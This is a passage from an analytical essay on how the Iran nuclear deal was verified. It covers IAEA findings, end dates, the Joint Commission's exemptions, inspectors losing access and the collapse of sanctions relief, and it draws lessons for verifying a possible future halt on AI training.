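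The argument resumed in 2018, when Israel released documents from an archive it had seized in Iran. Kittrie and colleagues read them as evidence of extensive progress towards a weapon and of a plan in mid-2003 to hide the work and continue parts of it. They fault the other governments for going ahead with the deal before the IAEA had finished its investigation. The agency's spokesperson responded to the release by restating its 2015 assessment (IAEA, 2018). That assessment had already described a coordinated effort up to 2003, so the archive did not overturn it.

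The IAEA began asking Iran about four undeclared locations. In May 2025 it concluded that three of them had belonged to an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that lasted until the early 2000s, and that some of the work had used undeclared nuclear material. It found no credible sign that such a programme was still running, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*. Findlay calls the 2015 closure a "diplomatic fudge", but he presumes IAEA officials expected the deal's wider access to eventually reveal more about the past. He thinks it did, slowly and with little help from Iran.

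The critics are right that the Board closed its investigation without knowing everything Iran had done. In 2015 the IAEA had found no credible sign that Iran diverted nuclear material to weapons work, but ten years later it was reporting undeclared material at some of the sites. Still, Iran had refused for more than a decade to admit to the weapons work. If the negotiators had added a full confession as the twelfth item on the list, Iran would probably have kept its centrifuges and gone without sanctions relief.

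### The Broader Conclusion

The IAEA has a procedure for giving the wider assurance that the critics wanted. Until the early 1990s, it concluded each year only that a country's declared nuclear material was still in peaceful use. Then inspectors discovered that Iraq had been hiding a weapons programme, and the agency's members negotiated the Additional Protocol. If a country applies the Protocol and the IAEA finds no sign of hidden nuclear material or activities, it can conclude that *all* the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. The agency calls this the Broader Conclusion and re-examines it every year.

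The restaurant inspector in the earlier example could finish her checks in an afternoon. If the health office asked her to conclude that the owner had no second, unlicensed kitchen anywhere in town, no single observation would settle it. She would have to compare his food deliveries with his menus, follow up odd invoices and at some point decide that she had looked hard enough. Another careful inspector might stop earlier or keep going. The Broader Conclusion is an overall judgement of this sort, whereas the January 2016 report was a checklist. The same difference would arise in an AI halt, where counting the chips in a known data centre is much easier than concluding that nobody is training a forbidden model somewhere else.

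By June 2026 the IAEA had drawn a Broader Conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63 that had the necessary agreements in force, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). The IAEA could not draw the conclusion for Ukraine because conditions outside Ukraine's control kept inspectors from checking some of its material.

The IAEA never drew the broader conclusion that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. Iran applied the Additional Protocol for about five years, but Findlay writes that it did not give inspectors enough access to be confident that it had accounted for all its past and current work. The 2015 vote had taken the questions about past work off the Board's agenda, but the inspectors still needed answers to them. According to the IAEA, its Director General said in 2025 that he could not give assurance that Iran's programme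 was exclusively peaceful until Iran helped to resolve the outstanding issues. In September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for breaching its obligations, the first such report in 20 years (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*).

### Transition Day

The deal gave the Broader Conclusion only a small role. Under Annex V, as published by the European External Action Service, it could bring forward Transition Day and the second round of sanctions relief. If the inspectors never reached that conclusion, Iran would be due the same relief on 18 October 2023.

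In *Broader Conclusion that all nuclear material remains in peaceful activities* (2025), an anonymous blogger reasons that Iran must have asked for this provision, because it had little direct relevance to anyone else. This is a guess, but it fits the text, since the conclusion could only help Iran.

On Transition Day the EU was to lift most of its remaining nuclear sanctions. The US government was to seek legislation ending the statutory sanctions it had been waiving, and Iran was to seek ratification of the Additional Protocol. The UN's limits on Iran's ballistic missiles would also lapse.

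By October 2023 the United States had been out of the deal for five years. Iran was enriching uranium to 60% and had made the IAEA remove its extra monitoring equipment, though it later agreed to let some of it back in. The UN missile limits lapsed on schedule anyway, because in 2015 the Security Council had set an end date that did not depend on any finding by the inspectors. Kittrie and colleagues write that Iran had systematically ignored the Council's call not to test such missiles, and celebrated when it expired.

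The EU's sanctions did not lapse in the same way, because its governments had to lift them, as they had promised to do. The EU announced in advance that it would keep them, and Britain kept its measures too. Iran called the refusal by France, Germany and the United Kingdom "an unlawful act", according to IRNA (2024), Iran's state news agency. Iran argued that its own breaches were a lawful response to the American withdrawal and to European failures to meet their obligations.

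### Limits that would end whatever inspectors found

Most of Iran's own obligations also had end dates, which mostly ran from Implementation Day. Perkovich, Hibbs and colleagues (2015), in *Parsing the Iran Deal*, set out the main ones soon after the negotiators finished:

- After 8 years, in January 2024, the strict limits on developing advanced centrifuges would begin to loosen.
- After 10 years, in January 2026, the cap on centrifuges at Natanz would end, and Iran could bring in more advanced models and enrich uranium with lasers.
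- After 15 years, in January 2031, the limits on enrichment level and stockpile would end, and Iran could enrich at Fordow and build new enrichment plants. Its commitment not to extract plutonium from spent fuel would also end, though it said it had no intention of doing so afterwards.

Iran's promise never to seek nuclear weapons had no end date. If the IAEA had found evidence in 2025 that Iran was breaking that promise, the finding would not have changed any of these dates. The other governments would have had to negotiate an extension or restore sanctions.

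### Should a date or a judgement decide?

End dates made the deal possible, because Iran would hardly have accepted permanent limits. In return, the other governments got time. Perkovich and colleagues expected that for ten years Iran would need twelve months to produce enough enriched uranium for one weapon, up from two or three months before the deal. An end date also protects the restricted country from a rival that keeps finding new reasons for delay, as France did with Libya.

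But a limit with a fixed end date expires regardless of the evidence. Kittrie and colleagues complain that from January 2031 Iran could have enriched as much uranium as it liked, even to weapons grade. Perkovich and colleagues had warned in 2015 that it could do so with more powerful centrifuges developed while the deal was in force. The end of the missile limits in October 2023 makes the fixed dates harder to defend, because the IAEA was then, in Findlay's words, "flying blind" on many crucial parts of the nuclear programme.

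Kittrie and colleagues would give Iran relief only for permanently dismantling its enrichment plants and missile programme. Setter and Lifshitz (2025), in *An Israeli point of view*, object that Iran received permanent relief for temporary limits. Setter is a retired Israeli general who worked on Iran during the original negotiations. As one alternative, he and Lifshitz propose a ten-year deal that Iran could renew, with relief lasting only as long as the limits. To get permanent relief, Iran would have to resolve all the questions about its military nuclear work and give the IAEA what it needed to reach the Broader Conclusion. Iran might be more likely to accept these terms than those of Kittrie and colleagues.

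Under these terms, Iran would not have received permanent relief in October 2023 without a Broader Conclusion, but it would have kept its temporary relief as long as it stayed within its limits. Iraq had no such intermediate position for most of the 1990s.

The proposal's weakness is that so much would depend on the inspectors' opinion. Iran and its opponents would both have strong reasons to pressure the IAEA, and a country in Ukraine's position could wait for years. Temporary relief may also be worth less than it sounds, because a company considering a twenty-year oil project wants to know that sanctions will stay off for twenty years. Even so, using a checklist for the first relief and an overall judgement for the last seems better than using a date alone, as long as the limits remain in force while the inspectors decide.

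## How independent the IAEA was, and what happened when it lost access

Relying on inspectors makes sense only if the people who want a particular answer cannot dictate it. That depends on who appoints and pays the inspectors, who lets them into the buildings, who decides what the agreed terms mean, and who can overrule the report. A verifier can be independent in some of these ways but not others. The restaurant inspector from the earlier example may be honest and well paid by the town, but customers can learn less from her signature than they think if the owner holds the only key and the mayor decides what counts as a violation.

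### Who appoints, pays and admits the inspectors

Governments choose the head of the IAEA. The Board appoints the Director General for four years with the approval of the full membership, so both Iran's rivals and its friends have a say.

Iran also had some influence over which inspectors came. According to Hibbs and Persbo, its visa restrictions before the deal kept out experts from some countries, mostly Western ones that supply the largest share of the agency's inspectors. Under the deal, Iran would accept about 150 inspectors, but generally only from states that had diplomatic relations with it, which excluded Americans.

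In 2013 the IAEA spent about €12 million on inspections in Iran, more than in any other country except Japan. The deal added work that cost €10.4 million a year by 2025. Voluntary contributions covered €4.6 million of that, and governments had pledged enough to last only until the following January, according to the IAEA (2025). A few governments could therefore have weakened the monitoring by not renewing their pledges, although in practice money mattered much less than access.

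The IAEA's access depended on Iran. American officials had spoken of "anywhere, anytime" inspections, but later explained that these are possible only under military occupation. The IAEA had come close to such access in Iraq after its defeat in 1991. The deal instead set a 24-day limit for disputes over undeclared sites. If Iran and the agency could not agree, five of the Joint Commission's eight members could advise what Iran had to do. The United States, the E3 (France, Germany and the United Kingdom) and the EU together had the five votes needed. Hibbs and Persbo thought that 24 days was too short to remove the traces of nuclear material, though Iran might be able to remove a few clean centrifuges.

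If Iran still refused access after the 24 days, the other participants' remedy was to restore sanctions, which might end the whole agreement. That threat was most effective while Iran valued the sanctions relief.

### The Joint Commission's exemptions

The IAEA did the measuring, but the Joint Commission, where Iran itself had a seat, could settle what the terms meant. In September 2016 Albright and Stricker (2016), in *JCPOA Exemptions Revealed*, alleged that the commission had used this power secretly before Implementation Day. They worked at the Institute for Science and International Security, the group that had criticised the closing of the file on Iran's weapons work, though it took no position on whether the deal should go ahead. Iran had met most of the conditions, they wrote, but some of its stocks and facilities would have broken the deal's limits without special treatment:

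- Low-enriched uranium in solid, liquid and sludge waste did not count towards the 300-kilogram limit. Albright and Stricker did not know how much there was, but a senior official told them that it would have put Iran over.
- Iran could keep some uranium enriched to nearly 20% as "lab contaminant", on the ground that nobody could recover it. The deal had required Iran to put all such uranium into reactor fuel.
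- Iran could keep using 19 hot cells larger than six cubic metres. These are shielded chambers in which technicians handle highly radioactive material. Iran used them to make medical isotopes, but large ones can also serve to separate plutonium.
- Iran could send surplus heavy water to Oman before it had found a buyer. The water remained under Iran's control but no longer counted towards its 130-tonne limit.

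The Obama administration described the exemptions to Congress in confidential documents on 16 January 2016, after the commission had agreed to them. When the allegations appeared, a White House official replied that the administration had briefed Congress "frequently and comprehensively" on the commission's work, according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S., others agreed to*. Publicly, the administration added only that Iran had completed all its required steps, as verified by the IAEA. *JCPOA*, by the Washington think tank Third Way, called the exemptions narrow and technical and found no sign that Iran had cheated or come closer to a weapon. Albright and Stricker were more concerned about the waste. They argued that separating uranium from it is usually straightforward and that a government racing to build a bomb might well do so.

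If the allegations are right, the January certificate was still correct under the commission's way of counting uranium. But the 300-kilogram limit was one of the eleven items, and the deal's public text made no exception for uranium in waste. Someone who read only that text would have taken Amano's finding to cover all of Iran's low-enriched uranium, and on that reading it was probably false. The hot cells do not affect the certificate's accuracy, because they were not among the eleven items and the public text allowed the commission to approve large ones.

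Someone has to interpret a list like this one, because the negotiators could hardly have foreseen every case. It was sensible to keep those choices away from the inspectors, who would otherwise have been making policy. But every member of the commission wanted Implementation Day to arrive, so none had much reason to be strict, and outsiders could not see what they had decided. Albright and Stricker wanted the United States to accept exemptions only if the commission published them at the same time. Publication would have had little downside and would have protected the credibility of Amano's certification.

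The next request came within months. In July 2016 the commission set up a working group to consider, among other things, 100 to 200 kilograms of low-enriched uranium that Iran had left in the pipes and tanks of a closed plant. A year earlier, American officials had told the institute that they expected Iran to empty the plant.

### The Director General reports and the Board votes

The Director General's staff write his reports, and the Board cannot rewrite the findings. It can request a report and vote on how to respond. Its 35 members are governments, whose votes reflect their political interests.

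The Board, for example, asked Rafael Grossi, Amano's successor, for a full assessment of Iran's undeclared nuclear material, which he delivered on 31 May 2025. On 12 June the Board found that Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities "constitutes non-compliance" with its inspection agreement. In a separate paragraph, it found that the agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material. Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June.

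Iran drew the opposite conclusion from the same assessment. Its Permanent Mission in Vienna argued in the *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General* that the absence of evidence of diversion "reaffirms the peaceful nature" of the programme.

The IAEA's statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council, but the Board put this off at one meeting after another. On 10 June 2026 it adopted the resolution *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026) by 21 votes to 3, with ten abstentions. In it, the Board recalled its 2025 finding of non-compliance, though some accounts describe the resolution as a new finding. The Board regretted that Iran had not remedied the breach, including by refusing information and access, and again stated separately that the agency could not verify the absence of diversion.

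The Board finally referred Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Murphy reported that the Council was unlikely to act, because Russia and China can veto any measure.

The United States and the E3 proposed the referral. Their joint statement, the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), described the earlier delays as patience and the referral as a mandatory duty. But the Board was able to postpone the referral for almost fifteen months, so in practice it was a choice, and Iran can fairly say that governments chose the timing for political reasons. That does not make Grossi's findings wrong. In *Statement by the delegation of the Russian Federation* (2025), Russia's delegation to the IAEA made a narrower complaint before an earlier vote, that Grossi had not asked the Board for a resolution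 in his report.

The agency's independence held up well in that neither Iran nor its opponents could make the Director General report something he had not found, but they could still decide how much he was able to find.

### How the inspectors lost sight of the programme

After Iran ended the deal's extra monitoring on 23 February 2021, inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants, but they lost access to the workshops where Iran made, assembled and tested centrifuges. Since then the agency has been unable to say how many centrifuges Iran has. Some of its cameras kept running, but Iran withheld the recordings. In June 2022, after the Board criticised Iran over uranium traces at undeclared sites, Iran had the agency remove its cameras.

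Inspectors lost what they call "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record from cameras, seals and visits. A complete record saves them from having to count everything again. Reinstalling cameras after a gap does not show what happened during it.

Inspectors could still measure enriched uranium. When the bombing began in June 2025, the agency had verified all but eight kilograms of Iran's uranium enriched up to 60%, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the Director General's report of 4 June. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks started and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

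Inspectors returned to the undamaged Bushehr nuclear power plant in late August. On 9 September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections of all declared sites would resume. Iran ended it on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution, and Araghchi blamed the vote. But Iran had already called the agreement void and had taken no steps to carry it out, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. The resolution therefore probably prevented few, if any, inspections.

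The agency stopped work again when the second war began on 28 February 2026. In June, Iran let inspectors into Bushehr but into none of its other declared facilities. Over the summer they inspected no facilities. In his September report, Grossi wrote that the agency "could not verify the status, for safeguards purposes, of these facilities". By then it could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had, where it was, or whether Iran was still enriching. It did not know the exact location of the newest enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and could not check Iran's statement that the plant had been attacked.

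Inspectors visited Bushehr again in the autumn. On 7 December Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the IAEA had no inspectors in the country and that Iran's Leader had not authorised talks, according to Iranian state broadcaster PressTV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026).

Keeping the inspectors out has also been dangerous for Iran. The Arms Control Association's *The Trump Administration Must Prioritize Verification in Iran Talks* points out that President Trump used uncertainty about Iran's programme as part of his justification for the February strikes.

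### Iran's case and the Western reply

Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, called the September resolution a "political tool" that had ruined confidence in the agency's "independence, impartiality, and credibility", according to the Associated Press (2026). He also said that Iran could not grant safe access while American and Israeli strikes continued. In November he said that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect.

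China and Russia support this position. In a joint statement that month, the three governments said that inspections could fully resume only after the attacks and threats ended and Iran received "credible assurances" that neither would recur. They cited Iran's approval of every scheduled inspection at Bushehr in 2026 as a sign of good faith, according to PressTV's *Iran, China, and Russia say resumption of IAEA verification hinges on end* (2026).

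The United States and the E3 answered at the Board on 19 November that Iran was "stonewalling". They argued that Grossi had repeatedly said no technical reason kept his inspectors out, and that the inspectors had long been ready to return (Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). In September they had acknowledged that safety concerns had affected inspections, but insisted that Iran could not suspend its inspection agreement under any circumstances.

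The Western reply leaves out the obvious danger that a bombed plant, even if it is structurally sound and free of radiation, might be bombed again. The United States, which signed the statement, was one of the countries that did the bombing. Iran may also fear that telling inspectors where its uranium is would give its enemies a list of targets. It wrote to the agency in February 2026 that normal inspections would be "inconsistent with Iran's essential security considerations".

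Iran appears to be holding back access partly as something to trade, and not only because of the danger. It cut back monitoring in 2021 and 2022, well before the bombing. In March and April 2026 it reported four attacks on the Bushehr site, one of which may have damaged a structure 350 metres from the reactor, yet it still arranged an inspection there in early June. Ten other facilities had also escaped damage in June 2025, but inspectors visited none of them between March and November 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), President Masoud Pezeshkian told Fox News in September that Iran was willing to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement.

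The attacks caused the first interruption, and Iran's own choices account for much of what followed, though it is hard to say how much while the strikes continue.

### "Not met" and "cannot tell"

Inspectors who count 5,500 centrifuges where the limit is 5,060 can report that Iran has not met the condition. If they cannot get into the hall, they can only report that they cannot tell whether it has. The Board put non-compliance and the inability to verify in separate paragraphs, but politicians often treat them as the same. Iranian officials say the country has stopped enriching because its plants are too badly damaged, and they may be right. Grossi's inability to confirm this is not evidence that they are lying, just as the absence of evidence of diversion in 2025 did not prove that the programme was peaceful.

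The right response to each answer depends on whether the restriction is still in force. If it is, it should stay in place whether inspectors find the condition unmet or cannot check it, because the other side promised relief in return for a confirmed condition. Similarly, a closed restaurant stays closed whether the inspector finds mice or a locked door. This can be hard on an honest owner who has lost the key, but otherwise restaurants would reopen without being checked.

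A finding of "cannot tell" is harder to handle once relief has begun. A clear finding of "not met" is a good reason to bring restrictions back. But if "cannot tell" had no consequences, a government could escape any limit by shutting out the inspectors. If that finding restored restrictions automatically, a rival could bring them back by making inspections too dangerous.

A better rule would make access a separate condition with a deadline, as the Iran deal did for disputed sites. A government that refuses entry without good reason would then fail that condition, whatever the site contains. If war or another outside cause keeps inspectors away, existing relief could continue while any further relief waits, and the government would have to supply what evidence it safely can. Someone would still have to decide who was to blame for the loss of access. In Iran's case, the Board could decide this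 only by a vote of its member governments, one of which had taken part in the attacks.

An AI halt would restrict every party, including any that wanted it to continue. If a finding of "cannot tell" left the halt in force, a government that was behind in AI, or afraid of it, could prolong the halt by keeping inspectors out of its own data centres.

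## Why a good report did not keep relief in place after the US left

In the spring of 2018, IAEA inspectors were getting into every site they asked to visit in Iran, and their findings favoured Iran. The United States reimposed its sanctions anyway. The January 2016 certificate had started the relief, and Kerry's confirmation had put the American waivers into effect, but nothing in the certificate obliged anyone to continue the relief. The waivers lasted only a few months at a time, and a president did not have to renew them, however good the later IAEA reports were.

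### Ten good reports

After Implementation Day the IAEA reported on Iran's programme every quarter, and by May 2018 Amano had issued nine reports. The EU also counted the January 2016 certificate, which brought its total to ten in a row confirming that Iran was keeping its commitments.

The reports gave numbers of centrifuges, kilograms of uranium and levels of enrichment, which readers could compare with the deal's limits. The figures were within the limits except for heavy water. Iran slightly exceeded that limit in February 2016 and again in November, and shipped the surplus abroad both times. On 9 May 2018, the day after President Trump announced that the United States was leaving the deal, Amano said that Iran was implementing its nuclear-related commitments.

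### A second certificate, in Washington

The US Congress had set up a certification of its own. Under the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, which Obama signed in May 2015, the president had to say every 90 days whether he could certify four things:

- Iran was fully and verifiably implementing the deal.
- Iran had not committed a material breach, or had put it right.
- Iran had done nothing, openly or in secret, that could significantly advance a nuclear weapons programme.
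- Continuing to suspend sanctions was "appropriate and proportionate" to Iran's steps to end its illicit nuclear programme, and "vital to the national security interests of the United States".

Inspectors' evidence could largely settle the first three. The Act also called the last one a certification, but it was a determination by the president. Iran could keep every limit and still fail it, because it depended on what the president thought the relief was worth.

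The Trump administration certified all four in April and July 2017, but on 13 October Trump refused to do so again. In his speech he complained about the heavy water and accused Iran of intimidating inspectors, but the legal ground he gave was that the relief was not "appropriate and proportionate". His secretary of state, Rex Tillerson, had accepted that Iran was in technical compliance. Ten days before the speech, the defence secretary, James Mattis, had told a Senate committee that staying in the deal was in the country's interest. So two cabinet members disagreed with the president about what followed from the same IAEA reports.

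The refusal gave Congress 60 days to restore sanctions by a fast-track vote, but Congress let the deadline pass and no sanctions returned. In January 2018 Trump renewed the waivers for what he said was the last time, and told the Europeans to agree to tougher terms. American and E3 diplomats spent the next months on a supplementary agreement, but they could not settle what to do about the deal's end dates.

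### The withdrawal and the case for it

Trump announced the withdrawal on 8 May 2018. His main complaints were that the limits on enrichment would expire, that inspectors had no unqualified right to enter military sites, and that the deal left out Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups in the region. He also cited the archive that Israel had just made public as proof that Iran had lied about never wanting a bomb. His memorandum of the same day mentioned the two heavy-water excesses, but nobody seriously argued that they were the reason for leaving.

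The best defence of the withdrawal is consistent with the inspectors' findings. They had confirmed that Iran was carrying out the deal, but the deal would allow Iran to enrich as much uranium as it liked from 2031. Meanwhile, foreign companies would invest in Iran, and their governments would become less willing to restore sanctions. A president who thought the deal was bad therefore had good reason to leave early rather than wait for a violation, which might never come if Iran could get what it wanted by complying.

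Defenders can add that Iran had fair warning. Obama never submitted the deal to the Senate as a treaty, which would have needed a two-thirds majority. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke such an agreement "with the stroke of a pen". That September, 58 of the 100 senators voted to advance a measure rejecting the deal, two short of the 60 needed. The State Department told Congress that the deal was not a treaty, an executive agreement or a signed document.

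This argument about the terms is serious, and the complaint about end dates was well founded. But the withdrawal failed to get better terms. Eight years later there was no replacement agreement, and Iran had built up its stock of uranium enriched up to 60%. Defenders of the withdrawal blame Iran's choices and weak enforcement of sanctions after 2021. Those may have made things worse, but anyone planning to leave in 2018 could have foreseen that Iran would respond and that a later president might have other priorities.

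### Why one country's exit was enough

To end the American relief, Trump only had to stop renewing the waivers and replace Obama's order of January 2016 with a new one. The sanctions returned in two stages, in August and November 2018, to give companies time to wind up their business. The UN sanctions stayed off until the dispute of 2025, despite an American attempt to restore them in 2020. The EU also kept its own economic relief in place, so a French company could still buy Iranian oil in December 2018 without breaking any UN or European rule.

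Hardly any did so, because of secondary sanctions. In July 2017 the French oil company Total signed a contract to develop part of South Pars, Iran's offshore gas field. After the US withdrawal, Total said American banks took part in more than 90% of its financing and Americans held over 30% of its shares. It asked the US government for an exemption, did not get one, and left in August 2018. Its Chinese partner, CNPC, took over its share but left the following year. SWIFT, a Belgian company that runs a payments network, also disconnected Iranian banks in November 2018.

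Iran exported very roughly 1.1 million barrels of crude oil a day in 2015, under sanctions, and about 2.5 million in the spring of 2018. By late 2019 exports had fallen below half a million, though estimates vary because tankers carrying Iranian oil often switch off their tracking signals. The economy shrank two years in a row. Exports later recovered to well over a million barrels a day, nearly all to China, where small refineries with no American business had little to lose from US sanctions. The threat of sanctions works on companies that depend on doing business with the United States, which in 2018 meant almost every large bank and oil company.

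An AI halt could have the same weakness. Suppose a verifier reports that the conditions for ending it have been met, but the country whose companies design most of the advanced chips disagrees and stops exporting them. Developers elsewhere would then be allowed to train new models but would be short of the chips they need.

### Relief that banks never used

Iran had trouble benefiting from sanctions relief even while the United States was in the deal. Its oil sales recovered quickly, but most large European banks still avoided business with Iran. In April 2016 the governor of Iran's central bank, Valiollah Seif, said in Washington that his country had gained "almost nothing" in access to the world's financial system.

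Banks had sensible reasons to avoid business with Iran. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas had agreed to pay American authorities almost $9 billion for handling transactions for Sudan, Iran and Cuba. Primary sanctions still kept Iranian payments out of the American banking system, so a bank had to make sure no dollar transfer passed through New York. It also had to check that its customer was not a front for the Revolutionary Guards, the Iranian military force that owns many businesses and was still under sanctions. A new president might also reverse the sanctions relief within a year.

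In May 2016 Kerry met European bankers in London to reassure them that they could do legitimate business with Iran. Stuart Levey, HSBC's chief legal officer and previously the US Treasury's top sanctions official, replied in the *Wall Street Journal* that HSBC had no intention of doing so. The United States had lifted the sanctions it had promised to lift, but Iran often still could not get paid.

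Inspectors had to make forty findings about what Iran had done, but nobody was responsible for checking whether a bank in Frankfurt would open an account for an Iranian importer. Perhaps nobody could have certified that, since governments can permit trade but cannot make a private bank take the risk. But a certifier could have reported on what governments did control, such as how long the US Treasury took to answer a licence request. IranAir, the national airline, ordered 100 Airbus aircraft, which needed American licences because they contained American parts. It had received three when the United States revoked the licences in 2018.

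### Europe's attempts to keep trade going

The EU first turned to its blocking statute, a 1996 regulation that forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions. In August 2018 it added the restored American sanctions to those the statute covered. Companies could then face a penalty in Europe for leaving Iran and a much larger one in the United States for staying. Most left and cited commercial reasons, which the statute allowed.

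In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which the German phone company Telekom Deutschland had cancelled its contracts with Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank. The court held that a company may end a contract without giving a reason, but if the evidence suggests that it was obeying American sanctions, the company has to prove otherwise. The court also took into account how much a company might lose by keeping the contract, and Telekom's parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States.

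In January 2019 the E3 tried to get around banks' fears with INSTEX, a Paris company designed to let Europeans trade with Iran without moving money across Iran's border. Suppose a German firm sells medicine to Iran and a French firm buys Iranian pistachios. The French buyer pays the German seller, and inside Iran the medicine importer pays the pistachio grower. Both exporters are paid without any bank transferring money to or from Iran.

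INSTEX needed roughly as much trade in one direction as in the other, and Europe had stopped buying the oil that made up most of Iran's exports. It completed one transaction, a shipment of medical goods in March 2020. Its shareholders, by then ten European governments, closed it in 2023 and blamed Iran for obstructing further deals. Iran had complained all along, correctly, that a channel without oil money was of little use.

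In July 2018 Iran also sued the United States at the International Court of Justice under a 1955 treaty of friendship between the two countries. In October the judges unanimously ordered the United States to remove obstacles to exports of medicine, food and aircraft safety parts to Iran while the case continued. The United States replied that its sanctions already exempted humanitarian goods, and on the same day it announced that it was ending the treaty, which required a year's notice. The court ruled in February 2021 that it had jurisdiction, but by mid-2025 it had still not decided whether the sanctions were unlawful.

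### Iran's response

Iran stayed within the main limits for a year after the withdrawal. In May 2019 the United States ended the exemptions that had let eight governments, including China and India, keep importing some Iranian oil. On 8 May President Hassan Rouhani announced that Iran would start to reduce its compliance, one step every 60 days, unless the remaining participants restored its oil sales and banking.

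- In July 2019 Iran's stock of enriched uranium passed 300 kilograms, and Iran began enriching to about 4.5%.
- In September it dropped the limits on centrifuge research.
- In November it resumed enrichment at Fordow.
- In January 2020 it said that it would no longer observe any limit on the number of its centrifuges.
- In January 2021 it began enriching to 20%, under a law that parliament had passed after the assassination of the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh.

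Iran cited paragraph 26 of the deal, where it had said it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part". Its first steps away from the deal were small and easy to undo, and it let the IAEA verify each one, so they look more like pressure on Europe than a rush for a bomb. The later steps are harder to read that way because they were harder to undo. Iran could dilute its enriched uranium, but its engineers would keep what they had learned from running advanced centrifuges.

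### Could anyone guarantee the relief?

When talks on reviving the deal began in Vienna in April 2021, Iran wanted a guarantee that no future president would leave again. President Biden could not give one. The most he offered, in a joint statement with the E3's leaders that October, was that the United States would stay in full compliance as long as Iran did. A treaty had no chance of getting 67 votes in the Senate, and even a ratified one would have given Iran limited protection, because the United States had ended the ratified 1955 friendship treaty with a single announcement.

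The negotiators could not rule out another US withdrawal, so they looked for ways to discourage one. One was a "technical guarantee", under which Iran would store its advanced centrifuges under IAEA seal instead of destroying them or sending them abroad. If the United States left again, Iran could quickly reinstall them. Another was a long grace period that would let foreign companies already in Iran finish their contracts without American penalties.

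The technical guarantee might well have discouraged a president from leaving. But stored centrifuges also shorten the time Iran would need to make material for a bomb, and the other governments were offering sanctions relief to keep that time long. The grace period did not have this drawback, although a president willing to abandon the whole deal could presumably abandon the grace period too. Iran also wanted time to confirm that relief was working in practice before it completed its own steps, which would have helped with the problem Seif had described.

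None of this was tested, because the talks stalled in September 2022, largely over Iran's demand that the IAEA close its investigation of the undeclared sites.

### The June 2026 memorandum

In 2016 Iran had finished its work before it got the main relief. Under the memorandum that Trump and President Pezeshkian signed on 17 June 2026, some relief came first, and no inspector had to report anything to start it. American officials read the text out to reporters, and Axios' *READ* (2026) reproduces it. Under point 10, the US Treasury would immediately waive sanctions on Iranian oil exports and on the banking, insurance and shipping they require. The United States would end all its sanctions only on a schedule set in a final deal, which the two sides gave themselves 60 days to negotiate. The IAEA would supervise the dilution of Iran's enriched uranium, also on terms still to be agreed.

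A senior US official described the arrangement as "a dial", according to KQ2, an American local news site. The official said the United States would increase the relief as Iran's behaviour improved, but did not say who would measure the improvement.

The Treasury soon issued a licence for oil sales until 21 August. Kurdistan24's *US Temporarily Eases Iran Oil Sanctions to Support Ongoing Nuclear, Regional Talks* reported Treasury Secretary Bessent's explanation that Iran had committed to allow free passage through the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for much of the Gulf's oil, and to let IAEA inspectors return. But *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) recounts that on 24 June Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, wrote that there was "no plan for access to the attacked facilities" and that a final agreement would settle inspections.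 The United States had thus granted relief partly in return for inspections that Iran said it had not yet agreed to.

The ceasefire broke down at the end of June, when the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships in the strait and struck back. On 7 July projectiles hit three tankers there, and hours later the United States revoked the licence for Iranian oil sales, which had lasted about two weeks. An American official said that Iran's actions were unacceptable and had to have consequences, according to AP's *US Revokes License that Authorized Sale of Iranian Oil* (2026). Argus Media had warned traders that a breakdown in relations could end the licence early.

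Iran's foreign ministry called the revocation a gross violation of point 10, according to the Russian state media report *Иран назвал отзыв лицензии США на продажу иранской нефти нарушением меморандума* (Колиниченко, 2026). Iran had a case on the wording, since point 10 continues the waivers "until the termination of sanctions" and does not make them depend on the safety of ships in the strait. But in point 5 Iran had promised its best efforts to give commercial ships safe passage, and in point 1 both sides had renounced force. If Iran was behind the attacks, it could hardly expect the United States to keep its own commitments.

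Davenport reports that the memorandum provided for a mechanism to monitor both sides, and that the mediators announced working groups on monitoring and disputes on 22 June. The licence ended 15 days later. The United States alone had decided to grant the relief, and it alone decided that Iran had broken its commitments and what the penalty would be. An outside body might have helped to establish who fired on the tankers, but the United States could have revoked the licence whatever that body found.

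An American official said at the time that negotiators were still working "in good faith" towards a final deal (Jewish Insider, *U.S. revokes Iran oil sanctions relief after Tehran continues attacks*, 2026). By November the memorandum had collapsed. *Vance leads behind-the-scenes push for new Iran deal* (Ravid, 2026) attributes the collapse to the attacks on ships and describes Vice President JD Vance working through Qatari and Pakistani mediators to restart talks. On 1 December Trump told reporters that Iran had not "lived up to what they were supposed to be doing" and that he was no longer looking for an agreement (Xinhua, *Trump says U.S. no longer seeking agreement with Iran*, 2026).

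## Snapback: restoring sanctions without a vote, and the dispute over whether it worked

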